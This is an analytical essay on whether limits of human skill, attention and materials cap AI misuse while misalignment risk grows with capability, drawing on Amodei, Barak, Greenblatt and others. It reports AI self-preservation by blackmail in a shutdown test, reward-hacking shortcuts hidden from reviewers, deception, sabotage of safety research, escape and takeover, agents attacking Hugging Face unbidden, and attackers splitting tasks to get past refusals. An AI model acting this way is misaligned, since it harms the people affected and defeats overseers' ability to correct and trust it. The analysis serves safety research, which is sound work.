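# Whether human limits cap AI misuse while misalignment risk grows with capability

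## Misuse, misalignment and the human limits in question

Artificial intelligence could contribute to a catastrophe through misuse, where a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, or through misalignment, where the system itself acts against the wishes of the people who build and use it. AI companies prepare for both, and people who work on AI safety disagree about which is the larger danger.

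One argument for prioritizing misalignment over misuse is that few people want to cause a disaster, and most of them lack the skill, time and materials to do it. On this view, these limits keep misuse within bounds however capable AI becomes, but they don't hold back a misaligned AI. The main reply is that more capable AI would also give these people what they lack.

Writers differ on how large a disaster they have in mind. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) defines a catastrophe as widespread harm, such as several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sets a higher threshold in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he defines the devastation of civilization as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output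 that lasts over a decade. The threshold matters because the people who would kill thousands for a cause presumably far outnumber those who want civilization to end.

### Two kinds of harm

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, give the example of a hacker who gets an AI system's help with cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The AI may work exactly as its designers meant it to, in which case the danger comes from the person's intent (Grey and Segerie, *The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025). Shah and colleagues count only uses that go against the developer's wishes, but the definition above also includes a government or company that builds a system in order to do harm with it.

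An AI system is misaligned when it pursues ends, or uses means, that its developers and users did not want. Shah and colleagues imagine a system that writes software and is rewarded in training for each change that the developers accept into their product. Getting changes accepted is close to writing good code but not the same, so the system learns to take unwanted shortcuts where the reviewers are unlikely to notice. This case is hypothetical, but companies have seen misaligned behaviour in tests. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, reports a laboratory experiment in which researchers told the company's model, Claude, that it was about to be shut down. Claude sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown, and other companies' models often did the same.

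The argument does not cover two other kinds of harm, accidents and structural risks. An accident is harm that the user did not intend and the system lacked the information to foresee, as when an AI running a power grid overloads a line without any sign that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organizations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. For example, humans could gradually lose control of political and economic decisions.

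Real cases can mix these kinds. Shah and colleagues mention a misaligned AI that recruits a criminal to help it copy itself out of its developer's computers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, so the border between misuse and misalignment is also in dispute.

### What an attacker has to supply

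A human bottleneck is a step in a harmful project that only people can do, and that therefore limits how often or how well anyone carries out the project. Suppose a project takes 100 days of work and AI eliminates 90 of them. Someone still has to work the other ten, so the project goes at most ten times as fast, and better AI won't speed it up further unless it shortens those ten days. If the person can't do the remaining step, the project can't be completed.

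Four such bottlenecks carry the argument: skill, numbers, attention and physical reach.

Skill is the most familiar of these limits. Amodei writes that weapons of mass destruction have so far been open only to "a select few with a high level of skill, specialized training, and focus." Anyone patient enough can learn part of that skill from textbooks and papers. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and written instructions do not convey. An experienced biologist, for example, can often see that a culture is going wrong before any measurement confirms it, but would struggle to explain how. Lack of skill most limits the disturbed people acting alone who, in Amodei's account, make up most individual bad actors. In a passage that appears in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he suggests that the unskilled among them might have had the most to gain from AI, though he grants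 that many terrorists are fairly well educated.

The bottleneck of numbers has two parts, which are how many people want to do the harm and how many helpers each of them needs. *Who would destroy the world?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016) argues that most terrorists would not deliberately cause human extinction, because their goals depend on there still being people. The Irish Republican Army, for example, could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity. This reasoning applies much less to mass killing short of extinction. It also leaves out the actors Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual," who would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. He assumes that some exist but does not estimate how many. An attacker who needs helpers has to find them, persuade them and trust them, and any one of them may go to the police. Laws and police forces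 affect both parts, as Shah and colleagues describe, because they stop some attacks outright and the threat of prison makes attacking unappealing to most people.

Attention here means a person's hours and decisions. A swindler has to read each victim's reply and choose a response, and a hacker inside a company's network has to work out what he has found and where to go next. A decision point is a moment when a person must choose or approve the next step. Someone who has to be present at every decision point can run only a few operations at a time, whatever tools he has. The same limit applies to crude attacks, since a person who uses a car as a weapon can drive only one at a time.

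Physical reach covers materials, equipment and manual labour. Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment shows its importance. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and no non-state group is believed ever to have had one. If physics had instead allowed a bomb to be made from some arrangement of glass, metal and a battery, any inventive science student could have worked out how to build one. Bostrom expects that many cities would then have been destroyed by nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen. Human motives are the same in both histories, but in ours the apocalyptic residual could not get the material. Bill Joy, whom Amodei quotes, made much the same point about real weapons a quarter of a century ago. He wrote that nuclear weapons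 required raw materials that were "effectively unavailable," and that chemical and biological programmes tended to require large-scale activities.

Different kinds of attack need different mixes of skill, attention and physical reach. A cyberattack needs a good deal of the first two but hardly any physical reach, while a biological weapon needs all three.

### What AI brings to it

Much of the debate is about AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take many steps towards a goal without instruction at each step. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research by an international group of experts, describes how agents may create files, take actions on websites or hand parts of the job to other agents. Autonomy is how much of a task an AI system carries out without a person deciding or acting. In a fraud with low autonomy, the AI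 drafts a message that a person edits and sends, while with high autonomy the person names a kind of victim and later checks how much money has come in.

Autonomy is different from capability, which is what a system can do, and from access, which is what its surroundings allow it to reach. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat autonomy, capability, access and persistence over time as conditions for a catastrophe that an AI causes by itself. They add that human misuse can do severe harm through systems with little autonomy, because the person supplies the direction.

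Uplift is the extra harm or success a person achieves with AI compared with the same person without it. Nobody can attempt a task for the first time twice, so an uplift study compares people who have an AI system with similar people who have, say, only the internet. The result depends on what the comparison group has, since an AI that recites instructions adds little if people can find them with one search. Law and caution also keep researchers from asking volunteers to make a weapon, so, as Bengio and colleagues explain, they often use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. It is also unsettled whether AI mainly makes skilled attackers more efficient or mainly enables novices.

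A bottleneck can remain despite a large uplift. If AI raises a novice's success rate from 1% to 5%, the uplift is fivefold, but 95% of attempts still fail.

AI companies try to keep their models from helping attackers by using safeguards. They train models to refuse harmful requests, use filters and account checks, and run separate software to watch for users who try to get round the refusals. A company may also reserve its most dangerous capabilities for vetted customers. Shah and colleagues add security for the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. A thief who has the weights can retrain the model and remove many of the safeguards.

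Nobody needs to steal an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and alter its parameters. Bengio and colleagues write that users can undo the safety training, that the developer has few ways to see what they do with their copies, and that nobody can recall a model after release. Openness also lets poorer institutions study AI and adapt it, for instance to languages that the large companies neglect.

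Safeguards and human bottlenecks both limit misuse, but the argument from human limits is about bottlenecks. A safeguard is part of the product, and it fails when someone gets around it or uses a model without it. A human bottleneck would remain even if the attacker had a capable model with no safeguards.

### The argument in premises

Set out in order, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

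1. Misuse on a catastrophic scale needs human work: skill, willing people, attention and physical reach.
2. Among the people who want such a catastrophe, that work is scarce.
3. AI does not remove the scarcity, even as it improves.
4. A misaligned AI does not depend on that work.
5. Therefore only the risk from misalignment grows without limit as AI improves.

"Without limit" in the conclusion means without a limit that human work imposes. Electricity, computer chips and the efforts of defenders might still hold a misaligned AI back. The conclusion describes how misalignment risk grows and doesn't estimate how likely AI systems are to turn out misaligned, so someone could accept the whole argument and still think misuse is the more pressing problem this year.

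Premise 3 can hold for a given kind of attack even if AI removes several bottlenecks, as long as one that the attack cannot avoid remains. So it can be true of one kind of attack and false of another. AI can also loosen a limit without removing it. If AI lets a thousand people do what only ten could do before, misuse still has a ceiling, but it is a hundred times higher.

The evidence on premises 1 and 2 is mostly historical, because no experiment can measure how many people want to commit mass murder. It consists of records of groups that attempted large-scale attacks before AI could help them, and the points at which they failed.

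The evidence on premise 3 is more varied because the bottlenecks need different tests. Evidence about skill comes from trials in which unskilled people attempt laboratory biology with and without AI. Evidence about physical reach comes from automated experiments and from cloud laboratories, whose machines run experiments that customers order remotely. Evidence about attention comes from tests of how long AI agents can work without people. Reports of AI-enabled cyberattacks, espionage and fraud between 2023 and 2026 provide evidence about several bottlenecks at once because they record what real attackers still did themselves, though they cover only attackers who were noticed.

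The most direct evidence on premise 4 is a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by AI agents that no person had ordered to attack it. Research on whether an AI could hire or persuade people to do what it cannot do itself is also relevant, because a misaligned AI that needs people's help would face some of the same difficulties as human attackers. The conclusion compares two risks, and the most direct evidence on that comparison is the judgment of experts, forecasters and the AI companies.

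## The argument from human limits, and the reply that AI removes them

The argument from human limits has no standard version. Its premises come from different writers, some of whom reject its conclusion, so any full statement is a reconstruction.

### Where the argument comes from

The misuse half of the argument goes back at least to Bill Joy. Amodei borrows his idea that large-scale destruction requires both motive and ability, so individuals pose relatively little danger as long as only a few highly trained people have the ability. Amodei adds that motive and ability may be negatively correlated. Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a disciplined personality. Such a person has a lot to lose and is unlikely to want to kill huge numbers of people.

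Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 10,000 has the ability and one in 10,000 has the motive. If the two were independent, one person in 100 million would have both, or about 80 people in a world of eight billion. If they were negatively correlated, there would be fewer.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, writes in his essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) that people who want to attack with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons face a physical bottleneck as well as an informational one. They have to get the materials, make the weapon and distribute it, all without anyone noticing. He points out that cyberattacks, which require none of this, are common, while attacks with such weapons are very rare. But he thinks biological weapons may depend on information more than the others do, because many potential attackers may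 be able to get the materials and equipment.

The half about misalignment comes from a separate literature, mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically all intellectual work better than people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung set out its best-known argument, the instrumental convergence thesis. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so an AGI has a reason to acquire them whatever its goal is. If it could overpower humanity, it would have a reason to do that too, since nobody could then interfere with its plans. One objection is that the AGI might lose more than it gained by taking over. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a sufficiently superior system would lose little.

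Amodei is less impressed by the thesis, which he considers "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" that people mistake for proof. His own concern is that AI models already develop strange behaviours for many reasons, and he expects some of these to be coherent and persistent, and some to be destructive.

The asymmetry between misuse and misalignment follows only from both halves of the argument together, plus the assumption that AI won't relieve the shortages that hold attackers back. Amodei thinks it will relieve them. Barak doesn't draw the conclusion either. He guesses that if AI turns out badly, it will be from many causes combined, with no single event to blame.

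### Why misalignment risk might grow with capability

In *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gives three reasons.

His first is that more capable AIs are more likely to become "egregiously" misaligned, meaning they strategically deceive their developers and work against them, without anyone detecting this or training it out. He connects this with opaque reasoning, the part of a model's thinking that people can't read, which he expects to grow. He also expects developers to get more of their models' abilities from methods that make misalignment more likely, such as reinforcement learning on very long tasks.

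The next reason is that as AIs become more capable, people will use them more and let them do more. People now usually check an AI's output when a mistake would be serious. Greenblatt thinks companies will later run AIs autonomously and on a massive scale, because that will be very productive.

Finally, taking power is difficult, and a more capable AI is more likely to manage it. An AI might quietly sabotage computer security or safety research while deployed by its company. It might also escape the company's control. Even then, it would have to outcompete humanity to take over the world, and Greenblatt thinks only a very capable AI could do that, however careless the company had been.

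He rates how bad the risks are at three levels of AI capability, expressing each as an equivalent chance of AI takeover. His figures are 0.25% for AIs that make AI research and development three times as fast, about 5% for AIs that make it ten times as fast, and 25% for AIs just capable enough to automate it fully. Someone who agreed with the first figure would accept a 0.25% chance of takeover in exchange for eliminating the risks at that level.

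The estimates assume that the risk is "basically unmitigated," meaning that the company does whatever is useful for other reasons but makes no special effort against egregious misalignment that isn't obvious. They also assume that the AIs have the properties and freedom of action that Greenblatt considers most likely. He calls the numbers very uncertain and expects much lower risk if models keep reasoning in text that people can read. A company that worked on the problem should face less risk than the estimated 25%.

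The estimates rise a hundredfold from the first level to the last, which fits the claim that misalignment risk grows with capability. But they don't show that misuse risk behaves differently, because only the first of Greenblatt's three reasons is specific to misalignment. The other two suggest that misuse risk should also rise unless something else limits it, since malicious users will also give more capable AIs more to do, and those AIs will do it better.

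Barak disputes the first reason. He models AI's part in developing its successors as a continuous process and expects misalignment to either grow or shrink, since he thinks it would be a strange coincidence if it stayed constant. He is optimistic that, with enough investment, developers can make it shrink as capability rises, without new discoveries. When current models go wrong, he writes, the failure is still related to the task. A model may follow the letter of an instruction but miss its point, or break common-sense rules to finish, but it generally doesn't pretend to work on the task while covertly pursuing an unrelated goal. These models can already plan at length. An OpenAI model recently refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, and the summary of its reasoning filled 125 pages. Barak grants that scheming may still emerge at higher capabilities, and that testing for it will get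 harder as models get better at recognizing their situation.

Even if misalignment becomes rarer, the risk from it could grow. The risk is roughly the probability that an AI is dangerously misaligned, multiplied by the harm it would then do. Suppose each new generation of models halves the probability and triples the harm. The risk then rises by half with every generation. If the harm still triples but the probability falls to a quarter of its previous value, the risk falls by a quarter with every generation.

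Sienicki and Sienicki treat the same problem as a race between capability and control. They define a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where C_AI(t) is what AI systems can do at time t and C_control(t) is society's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control. They warn that nobody has a common scale for the two terms, and that a widening gap doesn't prove control is inadequate, since the safeguards may have been stronger than necessary to begin with. Greenblatt's estimates rise so steeply partly because they hold control nearly constant while capability grows.

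### How a bottleneck caps misuse

Two examples with invented numbers show how a human bottleneck could hold misuse down while AI improves.

The first is a project with two independent steps, each of which succeeds 5% of the time. Both have to work, so the overall chance of success is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%. If AI raises the first step to 90% and does nothing for the second, the overall chance becomes 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045, or 4.5%, which is 18 times as high. Further improvement in the first step can't bring it above 5%, because the second step still succeeds only 5% of the time.

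The ceiling also rises once AI helps with the second step. If the chance of success at that step rose from 5% to 50%, the overall chance would be 45%, or 180 times the original. Premise 3 therefore depends on there being a step that AI will not improve.

The second example is about attention. An intrusion into a company's network takes 200 hours of human work, and the hacker works 2,000 hours a year. The table shows how many intrusions he can carry out as AI takes over more of the work.

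| What people still do | Human hours per intrusion | Largest possible increase | Most intrusions in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 200 | none | 10 |
| A tenth of the work | 20 | 10-fold | 100 |
| Five decisions of 12 minutes each | 1 | 200-fold | 2,000 |
| Nothing | 0 | attention sets no limit | attention sets no limit |

In general, if people still do a fraction f of the work, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/f. The first 180 hours that AI saves multiply the hacker's output by ten, and the next 19 multiply it by another twenty. So even if AI did 90% of the work in some attack, we can't infer much about how many such attacks one person could run next year, because that depends on how much of the remaining 10% people still have to do.

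Even when AI does all of the hacker's work, other things limit him, such as the price of computing power and the number of vulnerable networks. But those would limit a misaligned AI too, so they can't make misuse the smaller danger.

### The reply: attackers get the same AI

The main reply is that attackers can use the same autonomy that makes a misaligned AI dangerous. Amodei imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works for weeks without supervision, and can order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions. A misaligned model could do this work for its own ends with less human help, and an obedient one could do the same work for anyone who rents it.

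Amodei is most worried about biology. He expects future models to guide someone of average ability through a long and error-prone process, much as technical support helps a person who doesn't understand computers. This would break the link between ability and motive. In the invented population above, at most 80 people had both. If everyone had the ability, that number would rise to 800,000, which is everyone with the motive. No real technology would go that far, since a person also needs materials and persistence, but the example shows how much of the protection comes from ability being rare.

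The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that biological weapons may not appeal to potential attackers. The disease could well infect the attacker, it is hard to aim at particular people, and it doesn't suit the military fantasies that many violent people have. The process also takes months, which requires patience that most disturbed individuals don't have. Amodei considers this flimsy protection, because motives change and ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers have put in a great deal of time and effort. Still, he would bet that an attack won't happen as soon as one becomes widely possible. Patience matters a lot when an AI only gives advice and leaves months of work to the person, but it would matter less if the AI did most of the work itself.

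The physicist Michael Nielsen goes further than Amodei. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) assumes artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning systems that outperform people at virtually any cognitive task and can act in the physical world. He argues that the basic danger is the power such systems confer, whether or not any of them goes rogue. Engineering a virus or a nuclear weapon now takes considerable expertise and resources, and ASI would greatly reduce both. He expects models that refuse dangerous requests to offer only temporary protection, because other people will build or retrain models that don't refuse. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that retraining an open model to be far more helpful for obtaining pandemic agents cost only a few hundred dollars.

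However, much of Nielsen's conclusion follows from his assumption that an AI can do practically anything in the physical world, which already removes the bottleneck of physical reach. One of his own examples suggests that this bottleneck can still prevent misuse when the other limits weaken. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, said publicly that there was a very simple way to make a bomb, and his remarks prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs. As far as Nielsen knows, nobody has built one, and he suggests that a shortage of fissile material may be the reason.

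AI could also help attackers indirectly, by advancing the science they need. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) claims that nobody today could make a pathogen that kills everyone, because the necessary science doesn't exist. If AI packs a century of research into a decade, that science could exist by 2036, even if every model refuses to work on weapons. The missing science is a further limit on misuse, because it constrains experts as well as novices, and AI could remove it simply by being good at biology. One commenter objected that the post assumes AI will speed up biological research but not the institutions that manage it. Another thought that states have probably been able to make such a pathogen for decades and that none has wanted to.

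Defenders will have AI too, and Barak thinks it could help them more than it helps attackers. He expects AI to favour the defence in cybersecurity, since it lowers the cost of fixing bugs and could give even a small charity an around-the-clock security team. More generally, if intelligence depends on computing power and law-abiding users have far more of it than criminals, they should often win. He is less sure about biological weapons.

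If Barak is right, defenders would still limit misuse even after the need for human work no longer did. A criminal has to find his own computing power, and defenders can outspend him, but a misaligned AI may already be running on the defenders' computers, perhaps as part of their security team, and then their lead in computing power would help them much less. This seems a stronger reason than human limits to fear misalignment more than misuse, because it still holds if AI can do everything an attacker used to do.

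### How long people keep a role

Humans are a bottleneck to misuse only where AI can't yet do a task or an attacker doesn't trust it to. According to the shrinking-role argument, both reasons will weaken over time, so any cap measured today will soon be out of date.

The argument's best support comes from cybersecurity. In early 2026, as TechInformed reported, the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues found that fully autonomous attacks remained limited because AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks. The systems issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had already done, and failed to recover from simple errors without a person's help. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could complete autonomously was doubling every few months. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation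 for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites that finding and concludes that AI can replace skilled attackers. If the trend lasts and carries over from tests to real networks, eight doublings would take an agent from one-hour tasks to 256-hour tasks, longer than the 200-hour intrusion.

Attackers don't have to pay for this progress, because AI companies compete to sell businesses agents that finish long jobs unsupervised. An agent that can repair a large program without asking questions has much of the skill needed to break into one. A criminal can use that skill by getting past the agent's safeguards or finding an open-weight model that is nearly as good. Attacks can therefore come to need less human work even if nobody sets out to automate them.

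The reply that AI removes human limits is harder to defend for physical work. *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies worst-case outcomes, predicts that harms based on software will meet fewer practical barriers than those that need hardware, such as swarms of autonomous drones. It counts AI-assisted design of biological weapons as software, but somebody still has to make the agent and release it. Barak is referring to these steps when he calls the bottleneck physical.

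Misuse by definition requires someone who intends the harm, so AI can't remove that human contribution. This keeps the number of attacks lower than it would be if they needed nobody, but it doesn't limit how large an attack grows once one person has asked for it.

### Harm that spreads by itself

Ten times as many burglaries or frauds do roughly ten times the damage, because every victim takes some further effort. The table of intrusions suggests that attacks in general follow this pattern, but a contagious disease does not. After the release, the attacker needs to do nothing more, and the number of deaths depends on the disease and on how people respond to it.

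Low ceilings on individual attempts then give much less protection. If 100 people try the two-step project independently, with no arrests, and each has a 0.25% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9975^100, or about 22%. If AI raises each person's chance to 4.5%, still below the 5% ceiling, that probability rises to 1 − 0.955^100, or about 99%. Amodei has this in mind when he writes that a motive for mass killing, however rare, "only has to materialize once."

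Amodei's most extreme example is mirror life. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves, and scientists might one day build bacteria whose molecules all have the opposite handedness. Such bacteria could be indigestible to everything that now breaks down biological material, and in the worst case they could crowd out other life. A group of scientists warned in 2024 that researchers could plausibly create them within one to a few decades. Amodei thinks an AI far more capable than today's might discover how to make them much sooner. Nielsen uses the term "recipe for ruin" for any technology that is cheap and easy to make and could kill more than 90% of humanity. He says none is known so far.

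Human responses can still limit the damage. Barak recommends early detection of viruses, rapid vaccines and better protective equipment, which would also help against natural pandemics. He cites the COVID-19 stay-at-home orders as evidence that governments can take radical steps in an extreme situation. These measures limit deaths after a virus is released, but the argument from human limits depends on there being few releases.

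### States and company insiders

The scarcity in the argument applies to lone attackers and small groups, not to states, which employ thousands of experts and have laboratories, budgets and people who follow orders. The Center on Long-Term Risk regards war as perhaps the most worrying form of AI misuse, because new technologies have often proved destructive through war, and because biological weapons and autonomous cyberweapons look feasible soon and may be fairly cheap.

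The people who run AI companies have a different advantage, which is legitimate access to the most capable models, possibly in versions without safeguards. Measures that stop outsiders from stealing a model don't prevent misuse by a chief executive who is entitled to use it, or by a government that takes over the company. Refusals may still slow such people down if the company makes it hard for anyone, including its leaders, to obtain a version that never refuses.

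Rulers and would-be rulers have mostly been limited by their need for cooperation. To seize a country, or to turn a democracy into a dictatorship, a leader needs the help of soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse, resign or warn the public. AI that does their work would remove that check. Barak describes a "country of IRS agents in a datacenter" (the IRS is the American tax authority), made up of AI systems that "would not leak, whistleblow, or resign" when told to go after a government's opponents. A few leaders might then be able to carry out a coup that used to need thousands of willing people.

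Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider the extreme case, in which a few people have sole control of an obedient AGI that could dominate humanity. They say this group could take over covertly or manipulate whole populations into accepting its members as leaders, and they doubt that anyone can be trusted with that much power. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that AI surveillance and persuasion could make the resulting regime more stable than past dictatorships.

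One proposed defence is to train models to refuse to take part in a power grab, and Anthropic's written principles for Claude include a section on this. Barak shares the intention but thinks relying on such refusals is bound to fail. A model inside a classified system rarely has the context to recognize a coup, and he doesn't want AI systems deciding for themselves when to defy a government. He would instead give legislators, courts and the press strong AI of their own so they can keep watch on the people in power. An AI monitor can read huge numbers of documents, and its operators can then erase its memory of any secrets.

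The coup argument challenges premise 3 because a coup doesn't require AI to solve the hardest problems of physical reach. The state already has the weapons and buildings. The plotters lack people, and early on AI could do much of the work those people would have done. Whether a coup is a catastrophe depends on the definition. It could count as a severe disruption of the global order, which Chin includes, while falling well short of Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilization.

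### Which danger comes first

Misuse may do serious harm at a lower level of capability than misalignment, and therefore sooner. *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, an essay written when image generators were new, argues that AI systems improve gradually and soon spread from one research group to everyone. Some will be good enough for people to do harm with long before any can escape human control. The developers of the image generator DALL-E blocked pornography and pictures of famous people, but when the freely available Stable Diffusion followed, both were among the first things people made with it.

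The essay applies this to an estimate by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, which put the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control at 15% if AGI arrives by 2070. The author argues that the fund tacitly assumed humanity would first survive the deliberate misuse of weaker systems. The point is valid, but its effect depends on how dangerous the early misuse is. With a 90% chance of surviving it, the 15% becomes 13.5%. The author believes that the figure without that assumption is well below 5%. Early misuse alone would lower it to 5% only if humanity had a one-in-three chance of surviving. The author reaches the lower figure by adding other effects, such as the possibility that solving misuse also makes alignment easier.

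A commenter replied that misuse of weaker systems would stop humanity from reaching the alignment problem only if it were itself an existential catastrophe, which the commenter doubted. The author answered with the case of someone who orders each new model to become superintelligent and destroy humanity, arguing that the danger should surely appear earlier under those orders than under innocent ones. The commenter agreed in part but expected the two dangers to arrive so close together that preventing the first would gain little time. The commenter seems to have the stronger argument about human extinction, but the author has the stronger one about a disaster that kills a few million people, because causing one doesn't require a superintelligence.

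Another essay, *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, estimates that if AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control has about a 6% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and all other AGI-related causes together have about the same chance. Those other causes include not only misuse but also existing dangers that AI makes worse.

Anthropic's experience fits the view that misuse comes first, at least in biology. Amodei writes that by mid-2025 the company's measurements suggested its models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. Anthropic responded with stronger protections, including a filter that blocks content relevant to such weapons and accounts for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. A tripling would raise the invented two-step project's chance of success from 0.25% to 0.75%, which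 is far below any ceiling, but an increase of that size was enough for Anthropic to spend money on protections.

The period in which misuse is the main worry may also end. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* argues that AI adds to biological danger until some AI becomes powerful enough to eliminate that danger. If this interval is short, attackers would have little time to act, but developers would have equally little time to solve alignment. On this account, AI adds least to biological risk in the scenarios where the risk of an AI takeover is highest.

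### If neither danger had a ceiling

If AI became so capable that a malicious user only had to say what they wanted, human work would no longer limit misuse, which would then have much in common with misalignment. In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo suggests that people stop distinguishing the two. Some differences would still remain.

Misuse would still begin with a person the law might deter or the police might stop. Neither helps when well-meaning people give a misaligned AI an innocent task.

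Malicious users also have separate aims and often hate each other, so one of them going too far doesn't mean that the rest will. Copies of a single model, however, share its flaws and could all fail in the same way. This matters for Barak's plan to have AI systems monitor each other. Adding monitors catches more failures as long as each copy more or less follows its own instructions, but it would be useless if the copies pursued a common goal of their own.

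The remedies would differ and sometimes conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that nobody can use an AGI to carry out a plan unless it is aligned well enough to follow it, so progress on alignment can make the AGI more useful to a tyrant. They don't think the conflict is inescapable. To limit misuse, they recommend robustness against manipulation, methods for controlling AI systems, and above all good governance.

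Finally, it would matter who was in charge afterwards. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, leans towards the view in its title. People vary widely in kindness, and those willing to seize the world are more likely than others to be callous or manipulative. They may also be vengeful or sadistic, which the essay considers less likely in an AI. An AI that took power might even have learned many of the values its developers wanted, and failed only to learn that it shouldn't pursue them by force. However, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung count human extinction among the possible results of an AI takeover, whereas a human dictator would presumably want to keep some people alive to rule over.

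## Whether an attacker who delegates everything needs an AI aligned with him

An attacker can stop being the bottleneck only by giving up control of the operation. A hacker who still makes five decisions per intrusion can notice that his agent has misinterpreted his instructions and correct it. If he makes none, the agent has to pick targets, deal with surprises and decide when to stop roughly as he would have, perhaps for weeks. It also must not refuse halfway through or drift into doing something else.

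The argument from human limits can be defended against the claim that attackers will simply use the same autonomous AI as everyone else. The defense builds on Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's point that misuse itself depends on alignment. An attacker needs an attacker-aligned agent, one that reliably pursues what its malicious user wants, and if alignment is hard, it is hard for him too. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold an extreme version of the premise that alignment is hard. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*, they think nobody really knows how to align a superintelligence and it makes no difference which group builds one. On their view, a terrorist who built one to kill his enemies would presumably be killed too.

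If the argument is right, misuse can't escape human limits in a world where misalignment is still a major risk. When alignment fails, attackers have to keep making decisions themselves, so their working hours still limit them. They can delegate everything only if alignment succeeds, and misaligned AI is then much less of a worry. The argument is weaker because alignment comes in degrees, and an attacker may be able to manage with less of it than a company can.

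### Obedience, refusals and shared goals

An AI can be aligned with an attacker in three ways. It may not refuse harmful requests. It may follow his instructions as given. Or it may share his goal and keep pursuing it in situations his instructions don't cover.

Suppose an extortionist tells an AI agent to break into a list of companies and demand money from them. If the agent doesn't refuse, it will start, and if it follows instructions, it will work through the list. But if the police arrest his partner, only an agent that shared his goal would stop the attacks to avoid detection without being told to.

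Most attackers will be using an agent aligned with its developer. It will often refuse a malicious user, as *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) predicts, and it may do so partway through an operation, as some agents did in the Hugging Face breach. The attacker can hide his purpose by splitting the project into tasks that look innocent. But then he, or another AI he trusts, has to divide the project and combine the results, which brings back some of the work he wanted to avoid.

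Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think an AGI that was determined to resist misuse would mostly succeed, because it would be more capable than the people trying to misuse it. They aren't confident that developers will build such an AGI, since customers want an assistant that does what they ask. They worry about an agent that is controllable enough to carry out a long plan but not robust enough to refuse an attacker's plan.

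An AI agent aligned with an attacker would remove every bottleneck that AI can remove. AI developers, and any government that can coerce them, are best placed to have such an agent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call a system statically aligned if its goals match someone's goals now, and dynamically aligned if they keep matching when that person's goals change. Static alignment might be enough for a single massacre, but a dictator who means to rule for decades needs dynamic alignment because his plans and enemies will change. The difficulty of alignment is therefore better protection against a lasting dictatorship than against a single massacre.

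An agent aligned with nobody is useless to most attackers, since it might abandon the job or turn on them. The exception is what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", people who want civilization to end. They could accept an agent with almost any goal, provided it was very capable and indifferent to people. If the instrumental convergence thesis is right, such an agent might overpower humanity in pursuit of its own goal. These attackers don't have to solve alignment, and their task is easier if alignment is hard.

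### How reliable the agent has to be

One reply to the argument is that destruction can succeed despite errors that would ruin constructive work. A vandal may be satisfied even if an agent wrecks the wrong computers, but a company can't use an agent that pays the wrong people every month. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make the related point that partial alignment might be enough for a single act of misuse, which could be catastrophic with a very powerful AI.

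The reply is more convincing about the damage than about the steps that lead up to it. An epidemic can do harm without precise control once it is spreading, but a biologist who makes a mistake while growing the pathogen may have nothing to release. Many attackers also care whom they hurt, such as a state that wants to shut down an enemy's power grid without losing its own.

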